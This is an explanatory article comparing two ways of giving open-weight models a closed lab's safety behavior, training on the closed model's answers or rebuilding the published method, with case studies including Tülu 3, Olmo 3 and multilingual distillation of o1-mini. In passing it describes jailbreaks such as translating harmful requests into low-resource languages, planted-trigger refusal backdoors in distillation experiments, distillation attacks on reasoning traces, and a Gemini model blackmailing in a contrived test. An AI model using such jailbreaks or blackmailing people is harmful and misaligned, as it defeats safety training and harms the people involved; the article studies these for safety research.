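# Copying a Closed Model's Safety Behavior or Rebuilding Its Training Method: What Open Reproductions Show

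## What closed labs publish about safety training, and two ways to reproduce it

Safety training is the part of a language model's training that shapes which dangerous or abusive requests it refuses, which it answers, and how it does so. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their safety training in public papers but keep the models closed. Outsiders can send a closed model questions and read its replies, but they cannot download its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its developer discloses about the training data.

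Outside groups have tried to give open-weight models the safety behavior that closed labs describe. Some train an open model on a closed model's answers, while others follow the published procedure with their own materials. The resulting models can behave alike, but the two approaches support different conclusions about how much the lab disclosed.

### How a chat model acquires its behavior

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, including much of the public internet. The result is a base model. The only thing it does reliably is continue text, so if it is given a question, it may answer or it may write four more questions like those on a worksheet.

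To get a model that answers requests, developers use supervised fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on requests paired with good replies, called target responses. At each point in a target response, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. The model therefore learns the faults in the target responses as well as their strengths. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on a broad mix of requests.

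Preference training instead uses comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two answers to the same request. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a preference model to give higher scores to the answers that people picked. The main model then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, does not need a preference model. For an answer y, let h(y) = log[π(y)/π₀(y)], where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer and π₀(y) is the probability that a frozen copy from the start of training gives it. The method minimizes −log σ(β[h(preferred) − h(rejected)]), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen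 copy. This trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the frozen copy.

Another AI system, called a judge model, can replace people in scoring or comparing the answers. It can use a specification, the written rules or principles that the developer wants the model to follow. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes this as human-feedback training with an AI in place of the human labelers. This matters for reproductions because the judge's standards carry over to the trained model. A project that uses a closed model as judge therefore copies that model's standards, even if none of the closed model's text enters the training data.

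The last concept is distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines it as prompting one model, the teacher, and using its responses to train another, the student. Labs routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own large models, and the Allen Institute for AI used it in building its open model Olmo 3.

### What an outsider can see through the API

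A lab that distills its own model has much more information to train on than an outsider does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, contrasts access to the teacher's internal probabilities with access to its outputs alone. Suppose the teacher, at some point in a reply, gives 70 percent to "can't", 20 percent to "won't" and 10 percent to "can". The lab can train the student on all three numbers, but an outsider using the API, the paid interface by which software sends requests to the model, usually receives only one word.

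Some APIs once returned token probabilities as well, but access to them has become more limited. Microsoft lists them as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that neither model returns them, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

The loss can matter for safety behavior. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a planted habit of refusing whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text inherited little of the habit, while students trained on token probabilities could inherit much more. Broad traits did transfer through text, even through sequences of numbers. The result applies only loosely to ordinary refusals, which don't depend on a planted trigger, but it suggests that a student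 learning from text picks up rare, conditional behavior poorly unless the project's prompts happen to elicit it.

The models' original reasoning is also missing. Current models often write a long reasoning trace before the final answer, and if a safety method works by reasoning about rules, that reasoning appears in the trace. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* describes these tokens as "not visible via the API". According to Anthropic's equivalent page for Claude, *Thinking*, users can get at most a summary written by a different model. On the newest Claude models, the summary is off by default, and no setting returns the original trace.

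### What the papers contain and what they omit

Safety papers from closed labs usually explain the procedure and report some results. They vary a good deal in how much else they include, as two influential cases show.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) presents Anthropic's method of training a model to criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers under a short list of principles, followed by reinforcement learning on AI judgments. The paper discloses more than most in the field. It prints the sixteen principles used for rewriting and the sixteen used for comparisons, along with the wording of the prompts and worked examples. It also reports which settings made the training go wrong and gives exact dataset sizes, including 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, of which crowdworkers wrote 42,496 and a model generated the rest. But the procedure starts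 from an assistant that Anthropic had already trained only to be helpful, built on Anthropic's own base models, and the company released the weights of neither.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives less detail. It announces a method that teaches a reasoning model the text of its safety rules and trains it to consult them before answering. The announcement describes the training steps and shows one abridged reasoning trace. It reports that the company's o1 model beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safety training) while also refusing fewer harmless requests. But it does not reproduce the rules, described only as "OpenAI's internal policies", and the company kept the training examples and the model private.

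A reproduction has to fill in what the lab leaves out. *STAR-1* (2025), a safety dataset for open reasoning models, follows OpenAI's idea but had to use its own rules. It sorts harmful requests into eight categories, each with a policy drawn from the usage policies that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic post for customers. OpenAI's paper gives no way to tell whether these substitutes work as well as the original rules. Results may also depend on the starting model. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, by Jin, Wu and colleagues, points out that open models typically lack the advanced reasoning of OpenAI's o-series, and that the method's effectiveness on them is "understudied".

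### One request, two routes

Take an invented request. A man asks a chatbot how to read his girlfriend's text messages without her finding out.

The first route is behavior distillation, which means training an open-weight model, the student, on a closed model's answers so that it behaves like the closed model. The project sends this request and several thousand others to the closed model. The closed model declines this one, mentions that secretly reading her messages would violate her privacy and might be illegal, and offers to help him talk to her about whatever is worrying him. The project saves each request and reply as a pair, discards bad pairs, and runs supervised fine-tuning on the student with the rest. If the training works, the student now declines this request and others like it, probably in a similar tone.

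The second route is a method rebuild, which means carrying out a published training procedure without using outputs from the originating lab's model. The project gives the request to its own open model, which drafts instructions for installing a monitoring app and hiding the icon. The project has a written rule against helping one adult spy on another, so it prompts the model to identify where the draft breaks the rule, then to rewrite the draft accordingly. In the rewritten answer, the model declines and suggests a conversation. The project discards the draft and the criticism, and trains on the original request paired with the rewritten answer. This example is a small-scale version of the first stage of Constitutional AI.

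The two training pairs might differ by only a dozen words, but the judgment in them came from different sources. Suppose a father asks how to read the messages on his nine-year-old's tablet. The team distilling the closed model sends it the question and gets an answer that reflects whatever limit the lab set. They never have to learn what that limit is or why the lab set it. The team rebuilding the training method finds that its rule covers only adults, so they have to decide what to do about children. They can use the lab's explanation of how it settled such cases if its paper includes one. Otherwise they have to rely on their own judgment, and their model may end up safe in a different way from the original.

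Real projects can be hard to classify. One that follows Anthropic's procedure but has an OpenAI model write the revisions technically meets the definition, since Anthropic is the originating lab, but its safe answers still come from a closed model. Besides writing answers, the CNAS report lists filtering training data and scoring a student's attempts as uses of a stronger model. The starting checkpoint also matters, because an instruction-tuned one may refuse to help the jealous boyfriend before the project has done any training.

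*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small search model trained from scratch, sets a much stricter standard. It calls a model fully open only if every dataset and every computation behind it is public and free of proprietary dependencies. An open-weight model with undisclosed pre-training data fails that test, and so does anything built on it. Method rebuilds still start from such checkpoints because few groups can afford to pre-train a capable chat model. However, the checkpoint's undisclosed data may contain closed-model answers, in which case the rebuild has unintentionally copied some of the closed lab's behavior.

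### Did the paper supply the knowledge?

If the open model ends up safe, the knowledge that made it safe could have come from the paper or from the closed model's answers. A safety score cannot show which, because either source could produce the same score.

A lab can disclose information about its safety training by publishing its procedure or by selling API access, which reveals the model's behavior one answer at a time. The lab cannot take back a published paper, but it can monitor API access, ration it, forbid certain uses by contract or shut it off. It can also disclose much more through one channel than the other. OpenAI published the outline of its method for reasoning about safety rules, but sells access to models whose reasoning it withholds. Successful behavior distillation is evidence of what API access reveals, and would have worked just as well if the lab had never published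 a paper. Only a project that didn't use the lab's answers can show that the publication was enough, at least when combined with the materials the project already had.

An experiment could separate the two. The CNAS report, discussing how much Chinese developers have gained from American models, says that measuring this directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. It estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for frontier models, and the necessary inputs are unavailable anyway. Safety fine-tuning on a small open model is much cheaper (the *STAR-1* dataset has about a thousand examples), so an ordinary research group could run the comparison.

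Bai and colleagues used written principles partly for transparency, because the tens of thousands of human labels in conventional training often stay private, and even when a lab shares them, nobody can grasp their overall effect. A method that outsiders can rebuild also lets developers of open models add safeguards without depending on a competitor's API. Copying a model's skills does not seem to copy its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of harvesting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, warns that models built this way are unlikely to retain its protections. This warning does not count against distilling refusals on purpose, because by Anthropic's account the campaigns targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, and a student model that sees few refusals has little chance to learn them.

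Others worry that safety papers also reveal how to improve models in ways unrelated to safety. The concern has some basis, since little in these procedures is specific to harm. The same loop of drafting, criticism and revision can improve a coding assistant if the rule about spying is replaced with one about writing better code. Using AI verdicts instead of human ones also lowers the cost of training for any purpose. However, the published accounts leave out the most valuable part, which is how to train a capable model in the first place. OpenAI's procedure, for example, starts with training a capable reasoning model, but the announcement does not explain how.

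The labs' precautions suggest that they consider the API more sensitive than their papers. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) reports on an experiment described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, in which student models learned coding and defensive security work better from exact reasoning traces than from summaries. According to the same article, one kind of attack on hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new defenses have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. As distillers get less data from the API, outside developers who want the labs' safety behavior will depend more on what they can learn from the papers.

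## Recording where each part of a project came from

A project's description of itself is a poor guide to whether it depended on a closed model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) presents a "fully-open" family of chat models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory. The weights, data and code are all public, so anyone can inspect the process or rerun it. Yet the safety training was a case of behavior distillation, because OpenAI's models wrote most of the answers used to teach the Tülu 3 models what to refuse.

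A provenance record lists each part of a training pipeline and its source, which makes this kind of dependence easy to see. Seven parts cover most projects: the starting checkpoint, the training prompts, the specification, the target responses, the filter or reward judge, the hyperparameters and recipe, and the evaluation judge. A part can come from people, the student model itself, another open-weight model, the closed model that the project wants to reproduce, or a different closed model. Each entry should give the exact version of any model used and cite where the information appears. If the project doesn't name a source, the entry should be "not stated".

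### The seven parts

The starting checkpoint may be a base model that the project pre-trained itself, somebody else's open-weight base model, or an instruction-tuned model with its developer's safety training. It can't be a closed model. A model's name can be misleading about which type of checkpoint was used. Lambert and colleagues compare several models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and only one of them, NVIDIA's Nemotron, starts from the instruction-tuned version. The model card, the page that accompanies a download, usually names the checkpoint. If the card is vague, the training script will contain the full identifier, and for many model families the word "Instruct" in it marks an instruction-tuned version.

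Training prompts can come from crowdworkers, logs of real conversations, older datasets or a model, including the student. Their source determines which dangers the student encounters in training. Papers usually list prompts by dataset name, so a reader has to follow the citation to the dataset's own paper to find out who wrote them. Chat logs need separate entries for the requests and the replies. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, people wrote the requests and OpenAI's models wrote the replies. A project that takes only the requests has human prompts, but Lambert and colleagues used 100,000 whole conversations from the GPT-4 portion, which include the model's replies.

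The specification is often the hardest part to find because many projects never write one. A list of risk categories identifies the subjects to cover, but not how the model should answer a worried parent or a novelist who asks about them. If no written rule covers such cases, the model that wrote the target responses determined how to handle them, and the record should note this. Any rules that exist are usually in an appendix or in the code's prompt templates. People may have written them, a model may have drafted them, or the project may have copied them from a lab's published constitution or usage policy. Copied rules count as part of what the lab disclosed, which a method rebuild is supposed to use, rather than as closed-model output.

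A reader can trace target responses through the paper's account of how the team generated "completions", and then through the generation script, which has to include a model's name in order to call it. Dataset cards also help, but they may describe the original dataset when the project has since replaced its answers. A company's name in the answers is the most obvious evidence of a teacher model, but searching for one is unreliable because some projects filter out such names to keep their own models from misstating who made them. Lambert and colleagues removed examples containing keywords such as "OpenAI", and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on Ai2's later models, describes filtering out mentions of other developers.

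The student can also write its own target responses. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a reasoning model toward refusal, then trains it on the resulting reasoning and answers that pass a safety filter. For preference training, this part of the record also includes the preferred answer in each pair.

The filter or reward judge determines which answers are kept or score well. It may be a person, the student, an open-weight classifier or a closed model behind an API. Papers often mention it only in the data-cleaning appendix, but the code usually includes the judge's prompt, which shows the criteria. Swapping the judge is a good test of how much it contributed. *ThinkSafe* normally filters with Meta's open Llama-Guard-3, and replacing it with Ai2's open classifier WildGuard gave the 4-billion-parameter student nearly the same safety scores. An open judge may still have learned from a closed one. *Trust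 The Typical* (2026), which uses WildGuard's data to test a different detector, notes that GPT-4 labeled the training portion and people labeled the test portion.

The recipe covers the order of the training stages, the learning rates, the number of passes through the data and similar choices. These can come from the closed lab's paper, the project's own experiments or defaults in borrowed code. Recording the source of each choice shows how much of the working procedure the lab supplied. Small omissions can matter. Lambert and colleagues found that models trained with their code did worse than models trained elsewhere, and they traced most of the gap to how the software averaged the loss. Suppose two examples have n₁ and n₂ tokens and total losses l₁ and l₂. One way to average them is (l₁ + l₂)/(n₁ + n₂), which gives every token equal weight. The other is ½(l₁/n₁ + l₂/n₂), which gives every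 example equal weight. If a 20-token refusal shares a batch with a 1,000-token coding answer, the second formula gives each token of the refusal fifty times the weight of each token of the coding answer. A lab could publish its learning rate and batch size without saying which formula it used, and a rebuilder would have to guess.

The evaluation judge grades the finished model, and the paper's evaluation section normally names it. Teams also use evaluation scores during development to choose among datasets and checkpoints, so the judge influences training too. Lambert and colleagues guarded against this by keeping some tests unseen until the end, though none of those tests measured safety.

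### The decision rule

If a closed model wrote the target responses, the project is behavior distillation, and that model is the teacher. If closed models contributed only to other parts, for instance by writing prompts or judging answers, the project is mixed. If no part contains closed-model output and the project follows a published procedure, it is a method rebuild.

The rule applies equally to every closed lab, so a team that follows Anthropic's procedure but has an OpenAI model write the revisions is distilling the OpenAI model. That model's own safety training could make up for anything missing from Anthropic's paper.

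An open model that learned from a closed one is harder to classify. It seems best to classify a project by its immediate sources and note beside them what those sources were derived from. Otherwise, most projects would be impossible to classify, because they use open-weight models with undisclosed training data. The record therefore lists WildGuard as an open judge "trained on GPT-4 labels".

A project is also mixed if a closed model only grades the finished student, but this is a mild case because the team can save the student's answers and grade them again with an open judge. Prompts from a closed model are harder to remove, since the team would have to write new ones and train again. The record should therefore include details that the label leaves out, such as the number of examples from each source, and state its scope. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python solutions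 in Tülu 3, which matters for a claim about the whole model but much less for a claim about its refusals.

Mixed projects are common. *STAR-1*, for example, uses the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 to write its reasoning and answers but GPT-4o to sort the requests and filter the results. If the source of the target responses is missing, the project cannot be classified until someone finds it. A missing source for any other part is less serious, but the project still cannot be called a method rebuild.

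### Three safety datasets from Ai2

Ai2's safety data are a good example because Ai2 documents its sources unusually well and has reused the same prompts with different teacher models. The prompts come from three 2024 datasets.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes the largest, WildJailbreak, which has about 262,000 requests with answers, in four groups. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests across 13 risk categories adapted from an academic taxonomy. It also wrote 50,050 harmless requests that look suspicious, such as one asking for legitimate sites with copyright-free ebooks. GPT-3.5 wrote refusals for the harmful requests and helpful answers for the harmless ones. GPT-4 and Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral then helped turn both kinds of request into elaborate ones that read like jailbreaks, which added 82,728 harmful and 78,706 harmless examples.

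For the disguised harmful requests, the researchers reused the refusals that GPT-3.5 had written for the direct versions. For the disguised harmless requests, GPT-3.5 wrote new answers. A student model can therefore learn to refuse jailbreaks that would have worked on GPT-3.5. This is still behavior distillation, because all the target responses come from a closed model, but the student's resistance to jailbreaks is not evidence of how well GPT-3.5 resisted them.

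WildGuardMix is a dataset built to train the WildGuard classifier, which detects harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals. Ai2 reports 87,000 training examples and 5,299 human-annotated test examples. A project that trains on WildGuardMix prompts and uses WildGuard as its judge therefore draws on the same dataset twice.

CoCoNot covers requests, dangerous or not, that a model shouldn't simply answer, such as a question about when George Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*. According to Ai2's 2024 announcement, *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, the requests came from existing datasets or from GPT models, and people checked the evaluation set. It does not specify who or what wrote the training answers. *The Art of Saying No*, the accompanying paper, describes the training set as synthetic and the evaluation set as 1,000 prompts. The researchers also made a contrasting set of harmless requests,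 such as how to "break into" the car detailing business, to discourage needless refusals.

### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

For supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3 used 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from WildGuardMix and 10,983 from CoCoNot, which together made up about 12 percent of its 939,344 prompts. When Lambert and colleagues left these prompts out of the 8-billion-parameter model's training, its average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same.

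The general policy was to keep answers written by people or frontier models and to have GPT-4o replace answers from weaker models. The paper gives WildGuardMix as an example of a dataset whose answers were replaced. It doesn't say whether WildJailbreak kept its GPT-3.5 answers, but the classification is the same either way because the only alternative was GPT-4o. The source of CoCoNot's answers is less certain, but the other two datasets are enough to classify Tülu 3's safety training as behavior distillation.

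Ai2's Olmo 3 Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, reuse the safety prompts with new answers.

| Part | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Meta's Llama 3.1 base models | Ai2's own Olmo 3 base models |
| Safety prompts | GPT models, Mixtral, real users, annotators and older datasets | Reused from Tülu 3 |
| Specification | Researchers' categories of risk and noncompliance; teachers' judgment within them | The same categories; new teachers' judgment |
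| Target responses | GPT-4o and probably GPT-3.5; preferred answers from a pool of open and closed models | DeepSeek R1; preferred answers from Qwen3 32B |
| Reward judge | GPT-4o | Qwen3 32B |
| Recipe | Ai2's experiments, academic research and partial details of closed labs' methods | Ai2's experiments and published research |
| Safety evaluation judge | WildGuard, trained on GPT-4 labels | WildGuard, trained on GPT-4 labels |
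| Classification of safety training | Behavior distillation | Mixed |

The main change is that Ettinger and colleagues had DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, write new reasoning traces and answers as the target responses for the safety prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 41,100 prompts from WildJailbreak, 38,315 from WildGuardMix and 10,227 from CoCoNot, together about 4 percent of its fine-tuning data. The 32-billion-parameter model used slightly fewer. Preference training added 11,881 safety prompts, each with a preferred answer from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B.

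Ai2 may have changed teachers because closed labs hide the reasoning traces it needed. Its earlier choice of a closed judge was also practical. Lambert and colleagues tested five judges on the same 10,000 prompts, and the resulting models averaged 57.3 with GPT-4o and 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B. On safety, the model trained with Llama as judge scored 0.1 higher. They chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheaper per request and fast on large batches.

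Olmo 3 Think still relies partly on closed models. GPT models wrote many of the reused safety prompts. GPT-4.1 also rewrote a set of general chat examples from Tülu 3 for reinforcement learning and extracted reference answers from them. The Qwen judge compares the student's attempts with these references, so text from a closed model can affect the reward even though the student never trains on it directly. The base model also needs a separate record, because Ai2 deliberately added instruction data and reasoning traces late in its pre-training.

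Even if Ai2 replaced all of this, Olmo 3 Think would not be a method rebuild, because it doesn't follow any one lab's published safety procedure. The replacement would show that Ai2 can train a safe model without closed-model output, but not that a particular paper disclosed enough for others to rebuild its method.

The license notes are of limited help in tracing where the data came from, because a dataset can have a clear license and still consist largely of a closed model's answers. Lambert and colleagues accepted only datasets with clear licenses. They rejected ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, because the users who posted them had not agreed to their use in training, and they removed ShareGPT material from another dataset. But the same check let through the answers from GPT-4o. Ettinger and colleagues likewise dropped examples with noncommercial or unclear licenses. *WildGuard*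 (2024) mentions a plan to release WildGuardMix under a terms agreement, but the agreement was meant to limit harmful uses of the data.

After supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3 8B scored 93.1 on safety and Olmo 3 Think 7B scored 65.8. The gap can't be attributed to the new teacher, DeepSeek R1, because the base model, the rest of the data and the format of the answers had also changed.

The 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 68.8 on safety at its first release and 83.6 after Ai2 extended its reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300. The prompts for that stage fall under math, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. Ettinger and colleagues do not discuss the safety gain in their summary of the longer run. The gain may have come from the general chat data, some of which came from Tülu 3's training mix, with Qwen3 32B scoring the answers. A provenance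 record covering only the datasets labeled "safety" would have missed the stage in which this model's safety score rose most.

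## Training an open model on a closed model's refusals

Behavior distillation worked for Tülu 3, whose smaller version scored about 18 points higher on safety when its training included the safety data. Other projects followed similar steps and made the student model less safe. The result seems to depend on how safe the student was before training and which of the closed model's answers it was trained on.

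### The procedure

The first step is to choose the prompts. A student model learns little about harms the prompts leave out, so a good set covers many kinds of harm and includes jailbreaks as well as direct requests. It should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a Linux server, because a student trained only on refusals can fit its training data perfectly by refusing everything.

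Training on ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or code, helps the student keep its other skills and may also make it safer. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) transferred safety behavior from SafeLM-1.7B, an open model with safety built into its pre-training, to Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Without the training on ordinary instructions, the student's average on four general benchmarks fell from 51.10 to 47.35 percent, and its vulnerability to attack rose from 9.87 to 13.49 points on the paper's measure.

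The project then sends each prompt to the closed model through the API and saves the reply. Because labs withhold the reasoning trace and usually the token probabilities, the open model can learn only from the final text. A saved refusal shows that the closed model declined, but not which rule applied or how close the model came to answering.

The next step is to filter the closed model's replies. The model sometimes complies with a harmful request, misreads it or returns an error, and without filtering, the open model would be trained to imitate these replies. People or a judge model can remove them, but only if the problem is visible in the text. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an analysis of Google's Gemini, traces two odd traits (confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test) largely to the teacher model used in supervised fine-tuning. Removing the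 visibly bad examples often reduced these traits surprisingly little.

The project then fine-tunes the student with cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and a target response with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability for the token that the teacher actually wrote. Most of the projects described below used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the student's original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B and A contain far fewer numbers than W₀.

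A small calculation shows the effect of not knowing the teacher's token probabilities. Suppose again that the teacher gives 70 percent to "can't", 20 percent to "won't" and 10 percent to "can", while the student gives them 30, 30 and 40 percent. Training adjusts the student's raw score for each token. If the project knows the teacher's probabilities, the adjustment is proportional to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which gives +0.4, −0.1 and −0.3. If the project only sees that the teacher wrote "can't", the adjustments are +0.7, −0.3 and −0.4. The student then learns to avoid "won't", which is also a good way to begin a refusal, almost as strongly as it learns to avoid "can".

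The two adjustments are equal when averaged over many replies to the same prompt, but a project that buys one reply per prompt gets a noisy version. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for another common distillation loss. If a token doesn't appear in the sampled text, the teacher's probability for it has no effect on the update.

This can change how a student refuses as well as how often. In the planted-trigger experiments of *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, some students learned an invented reason along with the refusal, such as the claim that the trigger word was not valid in the database language SQL. The few refusals from students that learned from text alone read like ordinary poor answers.

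The last step is to test the student and, for comparison, its starting checkpoint on attacks from a source that did not supply the training prompts. A useful evaluation also counts refusals of harmless requests and includes a control student, trained the same way on data that doesn't come from the closed model. Without the control, researchers can't tell whether a change came from the closed model's answers or from fine-tuning itself.

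### Copying ChatGPT's manner in 2023

In early 2023, several open chat models trained on answers from OpenAI's models, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, appeared to come close to ChatGPT at very little cost. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much such models had really learned. They built their main dataset without the API, using ChatGPT answers that people had already posted online. It contained about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a dataset that compares ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They trained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of text.

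About 70 crowdworkers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal or better. The benchmark results were much less favorable. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 before the training to 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31.

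The student models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13 percent of the time, the student trained on the most data 81 percent, and ChatGPT on a second try 83 percent. Crowdworkers without expert knowledge could easily mistake this confident, well-organized style for accuracy.

Imitating one narrow skill worked better. After training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote, modeled on Natural Questions, the same LLaMA scored 27. Refusing harmful requests is also fairly narrow, and much of it is style, so it might transfer more easily than general knowledge.

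The researchers found some evidence for this using RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that often lead models to produce offensive text. Scored by an automatic toxicity classifier, the students' output was significantly less toxic than that of the models they started from, and toxicity kept falling as imitation data increased. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the reduction to the students learning to abstain as ChatGPT does.

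However, toxicity is a limited measure of safety, because polite instructions for breaking into a house would not count as toxic. The student models also began as base models with no safety training, so even a rough imitation of ChatGPT's polite style was an improvement.

### 28,000 answers from o1-mini

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out to copy refusals specifically, using student models that already refused some requests. They wanted to fix a known weakness in safety training. Developers carry out this training mainly in English and other widely used languages, so translating a harmful request into a language such as Bengali or Swahili can be enough to get past it.

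Their prompts came from XSafety, a dataset of 28,190 prompts in ten languages and 14 categories of harm. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that returns no token probabilities, answered all of them, and the researchers used its answers unaltered. The three student models were Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, all of which already had safety training from their developers. The researchers fine-tuned each model for two passes through the data using LoRA, which trained added parameters equal to about 0.5 percent of each model's total.

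The test was MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. Six of those languages (Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese) don't appear in XSafety, so the test covered new languages as well as new attacks. GPT-4o labeled each response safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). By this measure o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1 percent of the prompts.

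All three students gave more unsafe answers after training than before, at least in the runs the paper features. The table also shows repeated runs, a later experiment with only the simplest refusals, and results on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems.

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe before training | 12.5% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Unsafe after training, featured run | 13.9% | 21.6% | 8.3% |
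| Unsafe after training, average of repeated runs | 12.4% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
| Unsafe after training on simple refusals only | 5.9% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| GSM8K before training | 70.4% | 60.6% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K after training on all answers | 62.6% | 53.0% | 87.5% |

The repeated runs confirm the increase for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. Llama's four runs gave 13.94, 11.90, 11.68 and 11.97 percent, so three were slightly below the starting point. The four runs average 12.37 percent, but the paper prints 12.73, probably because two digits were swapped. Zhang and colleagues call Llama's increase statistically insignificant.

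Llama did not become safer in those three runs either. Its share of safe answers fell from 77.3 percent to about 71 percent because more of its answers were invalid. In Swahili, by contrast, Qwen's share of invalid answers fell by about 10 points from 87 percent after the training, while its share of unsafe answers rose, so the training had made Qwen coherent enough in Swahili to give harmful answers. An increase in unsafe answers can therefore partly reflect better language skills rather than a greater tendency to help with harm. But Gemma's decline was also large in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, where its combined share of unsafe answers rose from 2.9 to 16.9 percent, so better language skills can't account for most of it.

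The damage also appeared in larger models and without LoRA. When all of Gemma-2-2B's weights were trained, 19.8 percent of its answers were unsafe. Among larger students, the unsafe share rose from 3.17 to 11.6 percent for Llama-2-13B, from 4.76 to 11.6 percent for Gemma-3-12B, and from 6.86 to 7.71 percent for Qwen3-14B. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes over the training data didn't produce a net improvement.

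GPT-4o comes from the same company as the teacher, so its judgments needed checking. The researchers had people label 300 of the students' responses. People labeled 164 safe and 136 unsafe, while GPT-4o labeled 150 safe and 150 unsafe. These totals could be close even if people and GPT-4o disagreed about many individual responses. The sample was also not typical, since GPT-4o labeled half of it unsafe, compared with about 15 percent of the full results.

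Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged 3,150 of Llama's responses and marked 1.9 percentage points more of them as unsafe than GPT-4o did. This difference between judges is larger than Llama's 1.4-point increase but far too small to explain Gemma's increase.

### Why the students became less safe

One proposed cause is the kind of answer o1-mini gave. Some answers were one-sentence refusals, but others discussed the sensitive subject at length while staying technically safe. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned public works and employment, then explained why they couldn't be separated from his crimes. The Gemma student's answer to the same question described the themes that had attracted his supporters but included much less judgment.

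Zhang and colleagues call such answers "boundary" refusals. They had Gemma-3-12B sort all the training answers, and it classed 33.1 percent as boundary, 57.2 percent as simple and 9.7 percent as neither. When they trained new students on the simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were originally, and Gemma's decline shrank by more than half. Llama's results with the two training sets differed by 8 points, far more than its earlier runs had varied.

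That is good evidence that the selection of answers matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary answers. The new training set was also smaller, with 16,115 examples, and left out the 2,734 answers classed as neither, which include any where o1-mini complied with a harmful request. Training on a random selection of the same size would have shown whether size mattered, and removing only the "neither" answers would have shown how much harm they did. Training on simple refusals also gave the students little incentive to learn anything except refusing, so some of the improvement may be blanket refusal. The researchers didn't test the students on harmless requests, which could have revealed this.

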